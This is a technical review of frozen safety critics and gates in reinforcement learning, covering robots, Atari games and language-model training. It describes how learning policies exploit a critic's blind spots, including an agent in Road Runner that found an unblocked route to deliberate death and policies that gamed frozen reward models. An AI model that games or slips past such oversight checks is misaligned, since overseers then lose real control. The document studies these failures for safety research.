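On its own, the state-action critic rated 8.0% of unsafe episodes as safe under pushes on flat ground, judging by the last five steps. On uneven ground it rated 17.6% as safe, and its average warning before a fall shrank from 30 steps (0.6 seconds) to 25 (0.5 seconds). SafeFall, an alternative fall predictor, got worse by a similar amount, from 16.8% to 24.8%. The table reporting these results lists the critic's overall accuracy on flat ground as 62%, although the listed error rates would imply more than 90%. Because of this inconsistency, the figures are safer as a comparison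 between terrains than as absolute error rates.

These experiments change the robot's surroundings and disturb its movements, but they still use the policy trained with the critic. Action noise, which Ju and colleagues add to imitate a poor policy, is the closest they come to testing a changed one. However, noise changes actions at random, while learning shifts them consistently towards higher reward. A critic could cope with occasional random errors and still misjudge a new gait that the robot uses at every step.

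A critic that ignores the planned action is also less accurate in familiar conditions. *ReAP* (2026) trains a predictor of robot-arm failures that takes the planned actions as an input. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed and successful attempts, was 76%. Retraining it with every action set to zero reduced this to 60%. Giving the original predictor actions from a different attempt at the same task reduced it to 67%. The planned action carries information about failure that the image lacks, so a critic without it will miss some dangers.

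### Why a critic can be wrong without seeming uncertain

The same estimated risk of 2% can mean that 2% of similar recorded cases ended in failure, or that the records held no similar cases and the network produced 2% anyway.

Low estimates may be the default for unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended towards the best guess a network could make if its guess had to be the same for every input. For a classifier, this is the average label. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants determined the output.

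If a safety critic behaves in this way, its estimate for unfamiliar situations depends on the mix of examples in its training data. If 2% of the examples were failures, the critic would put the risk of a completely strange situation at about 2%, and the gate would let the robot continue. Because failures are rare, Ju and colleagues draw only a fifth of each training batch from safe moments so that the critic keeps learning from failures. A critic with the same tendency would then give strange situations a high estimated risk, and the gate would block some safe actions.

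This constant default isn't dependable. Kang and colleagues studied high-dimensional inputs, such as images, and found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that networks with unbounded outputs and no internal normalisation can instead extrapolate in a straight line from the edge of their data, eventually producing absurd values. It argues that the constant default is more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible number.

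Engineers often train several critic networks from different random starting values and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the training data cover a state or action poorly. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that this method can fail in two opposite ways. If the training objective fully determines the networks' outputs, they agree even where the data don't settle the correct answer. If it leaves the outputs partly undetermined, each network keeps some of its random starting values, and the size of the disagreement depends on how large those values were. In the paper's linear case, halving the scale of the starting values cuts the measured variance to a quarter, although the data and the true uncertainty haven't changed.

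Disagreement among critics can still be useful. In the example runs of Ju and colleagues, it rose sharply when the quadruped was in trouble on uneven ground, and also when the state-only version raised its false alarm. But agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Five critics trained on the same records, which contain no long strides, may all estimate the risk of a long stride at 2% even if the true risk is much higher.

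## Does the policy learn to exploit the critic's mistakes?

Training leads the policy to exploit the critic's mistakes because it makes rewarded actions more likely, and the gate determines which dangerous actions can earn a reward. A dangerous shortcut that the gate blocks never saves the robot time, but a similar one that the gate wrongly passes does, so training reinforces it. After many updates, the policy proposes more of the dangerous actions that the critic misjudges and fewer of those it catches. The critic's errors therefore do more harm than they would if the policy ran into them only by accident. This happens even though the learning algorithm has no information about those errors.

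### How reward favours false passes

The strength of this effect depends partly on what the learning algorithm records for a blocked proposal. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) records a penalty. Recovery RL credits the blocked proposal with whatever the fallback policy achieved. For the policy to favor a false pass, the false pass then has to earn more than the fallback policy does, which is often easy because the fallback policy ignores the task.

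Suppose a gate stops 99% of dangerous actions and no safe ones. At first, 10% of the task policy's proposals are dangerous, and the policy draws again after each block. Out of 1,000 proposals, 900 are safe, the gate blocks 99 dangerous ones, and one dangerous action gets through. The share of executed actions that are dangerous is

0.10 × 0.01 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.01) = 0.0011, or about 0.11%.

The critic's blind spot is the set of dangerous actions it rates as safe. Suppose that after more training, half of the policy's proposals are in the blind spot and the other half are safe. The gate passes all of them, so half of the executed actions are dangerous. The critic hasn't changed and still flags 99% of the dangerous actions in the test set that engineers recorded before freezing the critic, but it flags none of the dangerous actions the policy now proposes.

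The change can be slow at first. The policy starts with one false pass for every 900 safe actions. If each round of training raises that ratio by 10%, the dangerous share of executed actions is only 0.7% after 20 rounds, but it reaches 12% after 50 rounds and exceeds half after 72. An engineer who monitored only the first 20 rounds would see little evidence of the problem.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, warn that a gate that wrongly passes dangerous actions early in training can leave the task policy stuck proposing them. They argue that Recovery RL's way of recording blocked proposals doesn't solve this. Their own algorithm gives every rejected action a value of zero and assumes that rewards are never negative, so a rejected action can't look better than a permitted one. When the dynamics are unknown, their gate also keeps learning, so it can later reject an action it used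 to pass, and the action's value then falls to zero. A frozen critic can't make this correction, so an action it wrongly passes keeps its high value.

### Choosing the lowest estimate among many proposals

A gate can also favor proposals whose risk the critic underestimates within a single decision, without any learning, when it compares many proposals and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Srinivasan and colleagues' gate does this whenever no proposal passes the threshold.

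In the earlier example of ten actions that each had a true risk of 30%, the lowest estimate was about 15%. More proposals make this underestimate larger, though with diminishing effect. With 100 proposals and the same independent errors, the lowest error averages about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen action has an estimated risk of about 5%. With 1,000 proposals, the lowest error averages about 3.2 standard deviations below zero.

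Choosing the lowest estimate still helps if the proposals differ in their true risk. Suppose the true risks average 50%, and both the true risks and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest of 100 estimates is then about 15%, and the true risk of that action is about 32%, so about half of the apparent improvement is real. If the true risks hardly vary, almost all of the apparent improvement is error. This may well happen when a robot is already stumbling and every available action is dangerous, which is also when a gate is most likely to fall back on the lowest estimate.

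The effect is weaker if the critic misjudges similar actions in similar ways, as a neural network probably does. However, a learning policy can exploit such shared errors more easily, because the critic wrongly passes similar movements each time the policy tries one. An isolated error affects only one exact motor command, which the policy may never repeat.

### When a blind spot pays

A false pass attracts the policy only if it leads to more reward than the alternatives. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step for up to 500 steps, and a fall ends the attempt. Its usual stride is perfectly safe. A longer stride earns 1.2 points per step but has a chance p of causing a fall at each step, so its average total is

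1.2 × (1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰) / p

If p is 0.1%, the robot falls in 39% of attempts and averages 472 points. The safe stride earns 500, so learning favours it even if the critic allows both strides. If p is 0.05%, the robot still falls in 22% of attempts, but learning favours the longer stride because it averages 531 points. The loss of future reward therefore protects against the most dangerous errors, but the policy may still learn to fall far more often than an engineer would accept.

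A penalty of 200 points per fall would lower the longer stride's average to about 487, and learning would favour the safe stride again. The penalty has to apply to actual falls, because a penalty for blocked proposals has no effect on a false pass, which the gate doesn't block.

A policy can learn violations that increase its reward even when only some of its training tasks allow them. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), researchers rewarded agents only for their work on the task, and mixed ordinary tasks with tasks where breaking a restriction increased the reward. When a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations, the agent committed them in 18.8% of attempts in one setting, compared with 81.3% for an agent trained only on such tasks. But after 128 updates, the rate for the mixed training had risen to 97.9% in that setting and 83.3% in another. These agents didn't have to get past a critic,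 but the result suggests that making such violations rare in training may only delay their spread.

### A frozen classifier in Road Runner

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues saw a policy get past a frozen gate in the Atari game *Road Runner*. They watched a learning agent for about four and a half hours and blocked its disastrous actions. They then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate their decisions, and used it in their place for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

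The Blocker was simpler than most safety critics because it didn't estimate long-term risk. Saunders and colleagues chose only disasters that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, so whether to block an action depended on the current screen and the action, not on what the agent did later. The correct decision for each screen and action therefore stayed the same as the policy changed, and a changing target can't explain the later failure.

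In *Road Runner*, a bird collects points while fleeing a coyote. Losing a life on the first level counted as the disaster. Earlier researchers had found that agents learn to lose lives there deliberately, because dying at the right moment lets them replay part of the level. Replaying it was useful because the first level was a better source of points than the second, which takes a long time to master.

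At first, deaths were rare under the Blocker, and it stopped the usual version of this trick. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker did not stop this, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no gate. Deaths had spiked a few times before, but the agent's reward fell during those spikes, which suggests ordinary errors. The later deaths were part of a strategy that earned more reward.

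Saunders and colleagues suggest that the Blocker failed because the top of the screen looks different from the other places where the bird can be. They also spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. The rate for an agent without a gate was 0.005. Since corrected labels helped so much, labelling mistakes probably contributed to the blind spot. In preliminary experiments, the agent had also found different errors in an even earlier version of the Blocker, so fixing one blind spot doesn't guarantee that there are no others.

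The same method had no failures in two other games. In *Space Invaders*, the Blocker stopped the agent from ever shooting its own defensive barriers. In *Pong*, it kept the paddle out of a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, even with agents it hadn't been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the zone.

These successes fit the idea that a policy learns to exploit a critic's blind spot only if doing so earns reward. Entering the zone earns nothing in ordinary *Pong*, and the agent in *Space Invaders* didn't seem to benefit from shooting its barriers, whereas dying in *Road Runner* earned points. But the disasters in *Road Runner* were also more varied, which made them harder to classify, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

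The *Pong* agent received a penalty for each blocked action, but after mastering the game it still tried to enter the zone in about 1% of episodes. The attempts stopped completely only when Saunders and colleagues switched off both learning and the randomness in its choice of actions. They attribute the attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. A policy that keeps learning may therefore keep proposing dangerous actions that a frozen critic has to detect.

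### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Two other early studies froze a learned reward model, a network that estimates how good the agent's behaviour is. The policy learns to maximise the reward model's output, so the model's errors affect learning directly.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on comparisons between one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour. They normally collected new comparisons throughout training, but in one variation they used only comparisons from the beginning. As the agent changed, it reached situations that the early clips didn't show, and the model captured only part of the true reward. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same volley could go on indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people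 need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

In that variation, the reward model was trained only on early behaviour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested reward models trained on feedback collected throughout a successful training run. For each of nine games, they froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

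The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, although a finished model should have made learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, it did much worse. The predicted reward rose during training while the actual game score collapsed. This is probably because the new agent explored differently from the first one and came across errors in the reward model that nobody had needed to correct.

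Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. When the model kept learning, scores sometimes dropped temporarily as predicted reward rose, but new labels could correct the errors once the agent began to exploit them. The curves showing the collapse come from a single run per game. The other six games had no comparable collapse, so a frozen model doesn't always fail.

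These results are most relevant to critics whose estimate is part of the policy's objective. If failure earns reward, a policy can also exploit a critic that only blocks actions, as the gate in *Road Runner* shows. Researchers later found similar problems with frozen reward models for language models.

### Dangerous proposals that earn the same reward

Even a gate without errors may fail to teach the policy to stop proposing dangerous actions. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study gates that replace each dangerous action with the nearest safe one. Many dangerous proposals then lead to the same executed action and the same reward, so the learning algorithm gets no signal about which proposal was closer to being safe. They call this action aliasing.

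Suppose the steering angle of a car must not exceed 0.3 and the best angle is 0.1. The gate turns proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.3, so they earn the same reward. If the policy proposes 0.9, lowering the proposal to 0.8 doesn't change the reward, so the algorithm gets no signal to move towards 0.1.

In a simplified example with a simulated quadrotor, the policy's proposals were still outside the safe set after 50 updates. Treating the gate as part of the policy and computing gradients through it doesn't solve this, because a small change in a blocked proposal may have no effect on the corrected action. Markgraf and colleagues note that errors in the learned reward estimates can help, because proposals that should have the same value then get different estimates.

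A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action. In the steering example, with a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.04 for a proposal of 0.5 and 0.36 for 0.9, so the policy now benefits from moving closer to the permitted range. With a learning algorithm that samples actions from learned probabilities, this penalty improved rewards on pendulum and quadrotor tasks but slightly reduced them on a navigation task. Ju and colleagues use a similar term that pulls proposals towards the corrected actions.

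Markgraf and colleagues calculate their gates mathematically, so they don't study false passes. With a learned critic, action aliasing could make false passes more attractive. If nearly all dangerous proposals in a region earn the same reward, learning will move towards a false pass that earns more. The distance penalty draws proposals back towards the permitted range, where the policy is less likely to come across one of the critic's blind spots. But it also makes a false pass more attractive than the blocked actions around it, because the gate leaves the falsely passed action unchanged and it incurs no penalty.

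### Learning to cooperate with a fixed gate

Training a policy behind a fixed gate can also teach it to avoid triggering the gate. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Turning Safety into Competence*, using a game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately.

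They first trained a critic and a fallback policy against a simulated opponent that tried to cause failures. They then built a gate from the two and used it unchanged while the task policies learned to play, and again in the final games. The gate searches near the task policy's proposed action for one that the critic rates as safe, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. For comparison, they trained policies with four other safety methods, such as penalties for violations, and tested them without the gate and with it added after training. They also ran a version of the game in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

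| Policies | Wins, equal roles | No violation, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | No violation, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the gate | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Four other methods, gate added after training | 40.5–53.5% | 84.3–91.5% | 30.6–49.5% | 69.1–76.6% |
| Four other methods, no gate | 37.2–56.0% | 65.3–84.2% | 22.3–68.1% | 46.9–69.7% |

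Adding the gate after training made the other policies safer but not much better at the game, and in the attack-and-defence version some of them won many fewer games. Wu and colleagues explain that the gate kept interrupting these policies because they repeatedly proposed dangerous actions in some states. Oh and colleagues describe earlier reports of the same problem, in which a policy that doesn't take the gate into account repeatedly triggers it and the system swings back and forth. The policies trained with the gate did worse when it interrupted them, so they learned tactics that avoided interruptions.

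The table also gives some evidence that the policies did not learn to exploit the gate's mistakes. If they had, they should have committed more violations than policies that had never trained with the gate. Their safety record was about as good as that of those policies when the players had equal roles, and better in attack and defence. The gate was still imperfect, since the policies committed a violation in at least a tenth of their games. In ten real trials as attacker against a human opponent, the robot scored seven times and avoided violations in eight.

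But a violation meant an immediate loss under the game's rules, so the policies would almost never gain from exploiting the gate's false passes. The title's phrase "minimally exploitable" refers to weaknesses that an opponent can use. Wu and colleagues don't report how the rate of false passes changed during training. Their theorem assumes a perfect gate, which has no false passes for learning to reinforce, and they leave the effect of an imperfect gate as an open question. Zhang and colleagues also train a task policy on reward alone behind a learned gate, but their critic keeps learning, so their results don't show what would happen with a frozen one. A direct test would need a fixed gate with known errors and a task in which those errors earn reward, as happened in *Road Runner*.

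## What happened when the critic was frozen in robot-control experiments?

Researchers who froze a critic in robot-control experiments mostly wanted to know whether robots would fail less often while learning. They counted falls, collisions and dropped objects, and usually compared the totals with those of robots without a critic. Few compared a frozen critic with one that kept learning, so their results show more about whether a critic helps than about whether freezing it does harm.

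### Faster walking and larger turns

Srinivasan and colleagues trained each robot in two phases. During pre-training, the task policy practised an easy task. At intervals it made several attempts with the gate in place, and the critic learned from these attempts. The researchers favoured actions in them whose estimated risk was just below the threshold, to collect examples near the border between safe and unsafe. During fine-tuning, the robot learned a new task with the gate in place from the first step. Each phase of the walking experiment lasted 500,000 steps.

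| Task | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Faster walking | 0.3 metres per second | 0.4 metres per second |
| Walking with more grip | Normal foot friction | Friction 25% higher |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | A quarter turn | Three eighths of a turn |

For the navigation task with the two lava pits, they describe no change between the phases.

One of the two walking tests raises the target speed, which changes only what the policy tries to do, so the best-effort risks stay the same. The other raises friction, which changes how the robot moves, so even a perfect best-effort critic could go out of date.

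In navigation, the agent fell into the lava in about 1% of attempts during fine-tuning. The robot learning the faster walk fell about 5% of the time, and about three times as often when it used the same learning algorithm without a critic. With the critic, the robot hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the policy without a critic became better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that the gate could be too cautious on this task.

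These comparisons don't isolate the effect of freezing. If a policy without a critic falls about 15% of the time, a critic could lose much of its accuracy during fine-tuning and still reduce falls. It's also unclear whether the critic was frozen, because the printed algorithm keeps it fixed but the introduction describes training it concurrently with the policy in both phases.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested the walking robot without what they call online training of the critic. They report that with online training, the robot fell less often on average during pre-training and earned significantly more reward during fine-tuning, because the critic was less pessimistic. The plot's caption, however, mentions only failure rates during pre-training. The researchers use "online" for a small store of recent attempts that they train the critic on, so the comparison may be between a learning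 critic and a frozen one, or between recent data and older data.

If the text is right about fine-tuning, the fixed critic's main fault was blocking too many safe actions. A policy-specific critic can become too strict in this way when the policy becomes more careful. In the braking example, a critic frozen under the reckless policy would put the risk of approaching at 30.4%. If the policy later learned to brake 98% of the time, the true risk would fall to 1.98%, but a gate with a 10% limit would still use the old estimate and block every approach. Srinivasan and colleagues don't report fall rates for fine-tuning with and without online training, so the comparison provides no evidence about false passes.

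### Freezing the critic in the environment it learned from

Thananjeyan and colleagues made a clearer comparison using Recovery RL. They first train its critic and fallback policy on recorded violations, then normally update both, along with the task policy, as the robot gathers experience. In one test, they froze the critic and fallback policy after pre-training and updated only the task policy.

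The test used a simulated task called Object Extraction, in which a gripper has to lift a red block without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more. The score was the number of successes plus 1, divided by the number of violations plus 1. Freezing the two networks lowered the score much less than leaving out their pre-training. Thananjeyan and colleagues plot the scores and describe the difference only in words.

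Pre-training mattered so much partly because of how violations were scored. The score counts every violation since the task policy began learning, including those that a critic without pre-training has to learn from, but leaves out violations in the pre-training data.

The task also suits a frozen critic. The researchers collected the pre-training data with a simple controller that steered the gripper towards the red block, and they added random movements near the blocks to make toppling likely. Of the resulting 20,000 transitions, 363 contained violations. The task policy later reached for the same block, in the same environment and under the same definition of failure. It may have learned new ways to approach the block, but the random movements had already covered many of the possible actions near it.

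The critic's short horizon probably helped too. The discount for this task was 0.75 or 0.85, depending on the type of fallback policy, so a block certain to topple ten steps later adds only 0.06 or 0.20 to the estimate. Most of the estimated risk comes from the next few movements, so a change in the policy's later behaviour has little effect on it.

The critic apparently needed few examples, since the full method, with its later updates, still performed well after pre-training on 1,000 transitions. If violations were as common in this smaller dataset as in the full one, it contained only about 18.

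Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the fallback policy was already in control when a violation happened. If it was, the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. The shares below come from the full method, in which the critic kept learning. One type of fallback policy learns by gradients through the critic, and the other plans actions with a learned dynamics model.

| Task | Violations with fallback in control, gradient-trained | Violations with fallback in control, planning |
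|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Real robot arm avoiding obstacles by camera | 0% | Not tested |

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested freezing only on the original Object Extraction task, where the gate had nearly always intervened before a violation. Further training of the critic could therefore prevent few violations there unless it led to earlier warnings or a better fallback policy. With a moving obstacle, by contrast, the task policy was still in control in 45% or 73% of violations. On the real arm, it was in control in all of them, even though the critic kept learning. The researchers also froze the critic and the fallback policy together, so their results don't show how much of the small loss came from each.

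### A learned estimate compared with a simulated check

Oh and colleagues compared two ways of using a frozen critic and fallback policy. They trained both networks for two million steps, then kept them fixed while a simulated car learned to drive. In the first task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In the second, it had to circle as fast as possible inside a square wall.

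The value gate relies only on the critic's estimate, so errors in the neural network let some violations through. It still allowed fewer violations than either ordinary reinforcement learning in which a violation ended the attempt or an established method that limits the expected cost of violations.

The simulation gate tests each proposed action by simulating it, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. If the car comes almost to a standstill in time, the gate allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. With this gate, the car committed no violations in either task over five training runs.

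The check works because it always leaves the car with a tested way to stop. When the gate allows an action, the simulation has just shown that the fallback policy can stop the car safely afterwards. If the next proposal fails the check, the fallback policy can carry out that stop. The check doesn't use the critic's estimate, although the critic helped train the fallback policy. A poor fallback policy would fail more checks and cause false blocks, but it wouldn't cause false passes.

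The simulation gate removed the violations either by handing over control earlier or by rejecting actions that the critic had wrongly rated as safe. A more capable fallback was not the reason, because both gates used the same kind of learned fallback policy.

The simulation gate also didn't reduce performance. Reward was nearly the same with both gates in the first task and significantly higher with the simulation gate in the second. Oh and colleagues had chosen the value gate's threshold by trying several and keeping the one that gave the highest reward and the fewest violations, so the published result shows the value gate under favourable conditions. Finding that threshold on a real car might require many collisions.

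However, the simulation gate needs a simulator that predicts the car's movements accurately. On a wet road, for example, the car might need more distance to stop than the simulator predicts. There must also be a known safe state in which the system can remain. A stopped car can stay where it is, but a robot can't freeze halfway through a stride. The gate also takes a lot of computation, because checking every step of a 100,000-step training run can require about ten million simulated steps.

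Oh and colleagues report that the violation curves flattened during training, and they cite the policy without a gate as an example of one that learned to avoid violations. If a policy learned to exploit the value gate's errors, its curve should become steeper. But the car lost all later reward after a violation because the attempt ended, so the experiment is a weak test of exploitation.

### Failures that depended on the pre-training run

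Some robots can't avoid danger just by stopping. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) studies two of them in simulation: a cart that must balance a pole while moving to chosen positions, and a drone that must fly to chosen points. Both fail if they take random actions or do almost nothing.

The researchers first trained a fallback policy and its critics for 2 million steps on the cart and 2.5 million on the drone. They then froze these networks while a task policy learned to reach goals. The critics estimate how the frozen fallback policy would perform if it took over, so any failures can't be due to a changing target.

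One set of critics predicts how many steps the fallback policy would need to return the robot to a balanced state. Another predicts how close the robot would come to failing on the way. Each critic outputs a range of possible outcomes rather than a single average, and the gate uses the average of the worst tenth. On the cart, the fallback policy takes over when the predicted recovery time exceeds 70 steps. The task policy regains control once the predicted recovery time for its action falls below 30 steps.

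Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four fallback policies for the cart and three for the drone. They then trained three task policies behind each one:

| Robot | Runs | Task-policy training | Most failures in one run | Fewest failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 12 | 500,000 steps | 27 | 0 |
| Drone | 9 | 1,000,000 steps | 7 | 0 |

An attempt lasts at most 500 steps, so each cart run contained at least about 1,000 attempts and each drone run at least about 2,000. The worst cart run therefore failed in at most about 2.7% of attempts, and the worst drone run in at most about 0.35%.

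On the cart, the number of failures depended strongly on the pre-trained networks. With one fallback policy and its critics, all three task policies learned without any failures, but with another, the worst run had more than 25. The four sets of networks had the same design and amount of training, and differed only in their random starting values and experience. A good result with one frozen critic is therefore weak evidence that another critic trained in the same way will be safe.

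In every failure on the cart, the fallback policy was already in control, so the gate had detected the danger too late. In a typical failed attempt, the critics' estimates disagreed strongly before the pole fell, and the disagreement fluctuated as control switched between the policies. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the task policy, which has different goals and leads the cart into states that the fallback policy rarely visited in pre-training.

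The gate's design may also have contributed to the late switching. According to the printed algorithm, while the task policy is in control, the gate rates the action the fallback policy would take in the current state, not the one the task policy proposes. So even with accurate critics, the task policy could take a dangerous action in a state from which the fallback policy could still have recovered. The gate would react only at the next step, when recovery might be much harder.

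A stricter gate, with both limits set to 30 steps, prevented failures in every run but let the cart reach few of its goals. With both limits set to 70, the cart reached more goals but failed very often. Even with the chosen limits of 70 and 30, it reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a policy trained without a gate. Some of the goals were close to the ends of the track, where the gate kept interrupting the task policy. The drone reached almost as many goals with the gate as without it, although its results varied more between runs.

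Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest continuing to train the fallback policy while the task policy learns, or making the gate respond to disagreement among the critics. They tested neither change, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the failures an updated critic would have prevented.

### A frozen critic with changed actions

*Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) also uses a pre-trained critic as a gate, but no policy learns while the gate filters its actions. The researchers first train an adversary, a policy that tries to cause as many violations as possible. They then use the adversary's critic as the gate. This critic estimates how much harm can follow an action if the adversary acts afterwards.

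This target doesn't depend on the task policy, and it is very pessimistic. In the braking example, an adversary would always choose the late swerve, so the critic would estimate the risk of approaching at 50%, whether the actual driver was careful or reckless. A gate with a 10% limit would block the approach. Rahman and colleagues choose a different threshold for each environment, which can offset some of this pessimism.

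The researchers trained the task policy separately and switched on the gate only when they ran the finished system. In navigation tasks, they disturbed the agent's actions either at random or with harmful alternatives, and in some tests they also made the dynamics vary ten times as much as in training. Their system did better than seven other methods and kept its safety score above 75%. The paper's results section gives this figure as a minimum, but the abstract gives it as an average.

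The score is the share of the maximum attempt length that passes before a violation. An agent that always crashed three quarters of the way through would score 75%, so a 75% score doesn't mean that 75% of attempts were free of violations. The disturbed actions test whether the gate can cope with behaviour that the task policy wouldn't normally choose. But getting past the gate doesn't make those actions more likely, as it would if the policy were still learning from reward.

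### What failure counts leave out

None of the four studies in which a policy learned behind the gate reports how far the critic's estimates were from actual failure rates on the later policy's states and actions. The disagreement measured by Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues comes closest, but it isn't a direct measure of error. The shares of violations reported by Thananjeyan and colleagues show which violations the gate failed to predict, but not how often it allowed dangerous actions in total, since some of those actions may have ended safely by luck.

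A critic can get worse while the number of failures stays the same. Suppose every dangerous action that passes the gate causes a fall. If a new policy proposes 1,000 dangerous actions and the gate passes 5% of them, there are 50 falls. If the policy later proposes only 100 dangerous actions but the gate passes half of them, there are still 50 falls, even though the critic now misses dangerous actions at ten times the rate.

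Failure counts also leave out false blocks. A gate that never let the robot move would prevent every fall, and the problem would show up only in the reward. Low reward is ambiguous too, because the policy may have learned the task badly or the gate may have blocked actions the policy needed.

More recent robotics research often avoids freezing the critic, so it provides little evidence. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains the critic alongside a large model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The stated reason is to keep the critic calibrated as the policy drifts. *BarrierFormer* (2026) tests freezing the network that processes the robot's recent history and the part that predicts its movements, but the critic still learns, so the test doesn't show how a fully frozen critic would have performed. The researchers prefer to update everything, partly because fresh data from the current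 policy reduce the mismatch with the training data.

In a simulator, researchers could measure the critic's error directly. They would save states that the later policy reaches, try each proposed action many times from the same state, and then let the policy the critic assumes take over. With 1,000 repetitions, they could usually measure a true risk of 10% to within about two percentage points. If the critic discounts later failures, they would need to discount the simulated failures the same way. The test should include the proposals that the gate blocked, because the robot never carries them out, so ordinary training records can't show which were safe.

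## What happened when critics were frozen in language-model training?

In language-model training, critics mostly estimate whether the model will succeed at a task, such as solving a maths problem, rather than whether it will do harm, so the results apply to safety critics only by analogy. But these experiments measure more directly than the robot studies how a frozen critic's accuracy changes during training. A program can easily check thousands of finished answers, and a wrong answer does no damage, so researchers can compare the critic's estimates with actual outcomes at any point in training.

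### Following a frozen critic's gradient

Han and colleagues trained a language model with gradients through a critic that they normally kept updating. When they froze the critic, the model failed almost every problem. The model starts from random noise and refines it over 64 steps into a list of numbers, which it then converts into words. In the Game24 task, it must use arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers, and a program checks the answer. The critic takes the unfinished list as input and estimates the probability that the answer will be correct. Training adjusts the model to raise that estimate.

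The critic was accurate at first. Han and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 attempts by the starting model. When it chose among eight attempts at the same problem, it picked a correct one 94% of the time, compared with 55% for a random choice.

With the frozen critic, accuracy on new problems rose from 44.0% to a peak of 49.3%, then fell to 0.5% by the end of training. Between iterations 250 and 1,500, the critic's estimate of success on the training problems climbed from about 3 logits to over 80, while the share that the model actually solved fell from 78% to 0%. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so 3 logits means a 95% chance of success, and 80 means odds of more than 10³⁴ to 1.

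In another run, Han and colleagues refitted the critic on fresh answers after every update of the model. Accuracy peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%. Both runs started from the same critic, so its initial accuracy can't explain the difference. Neither pre-training the frozen critic on more attempts nor using a more detailed design prevented the collapse. The refitting changed only a small network at the critic's output, while the large network that reads the list stayed frozen in both runs.

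The training objective probably made the collapse worse. The algorithm raises the logit, which has no upper limit and can keep growing when the probability is already near 100%, so training kept pushing the model towards whatever the critic overrated. Han and colleagues had a good reason for this choice, because raising the probability instead lowered final accuracy by 6.1 points when the critic was refitted. The frozen run shows how badly this arrangement can fail, but they report it only for Game24 and a small model, which is too little to tell how often it fails.

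### When the ranking holds but the threshold drifts

A critic can keep ranking answers correctly and still make a bad gate, because a gate also depends on where the scores lie relative to its threshold. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, measured ranking and gating separately. They trained a critic on about 560,000 checked answers to estimate whether a language model's solution to a maths problem was correct, then froze it and used it in place of the answer checker. An answer earned 1 point if its length-corrected score was above 0.5215, and nothing otherwise. They had chosen this threshold on 512 answers so that the share that passed matched the share that were correct.

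To see whether the critic ranked answers less well as training went on, they had it score 1,024 answers from each of several points in training. They measured its ranking by AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. In four runs where training stayed healthy, the AUC showed no significant trend over about 300 steps.

The threshold that best separated correct from wrong answers was less stable. In the healthy runs, it moved between 0.33 and 0.64, while the gate stayed at 0.5215. This comparison is approximate because the best thresholds apply to scores without the length correction. In the runs that used only the frozen critic as a reward, the share of answers that passed exceeded the share that were correct by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points at first, and by 4.5 to 5.4 points by step 300. This gap is the share of false passes minus the share of false blocks,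 so false passes may have been more common than the gap indicates.

In one degenerate run, the ranking itself got worse. That run used the corrected score as the reward instead of a yes or no, and the model learned to write longer and longer answers. The share of answers finished within the length limit fell from 36% to 2%, and the AUC fell from 0.968 at step 80 to 0.932 at step 250. Hongyang Li and colleagues conclude that the critic hadn't changed but was rating a kind of answer it had never been fitted on.

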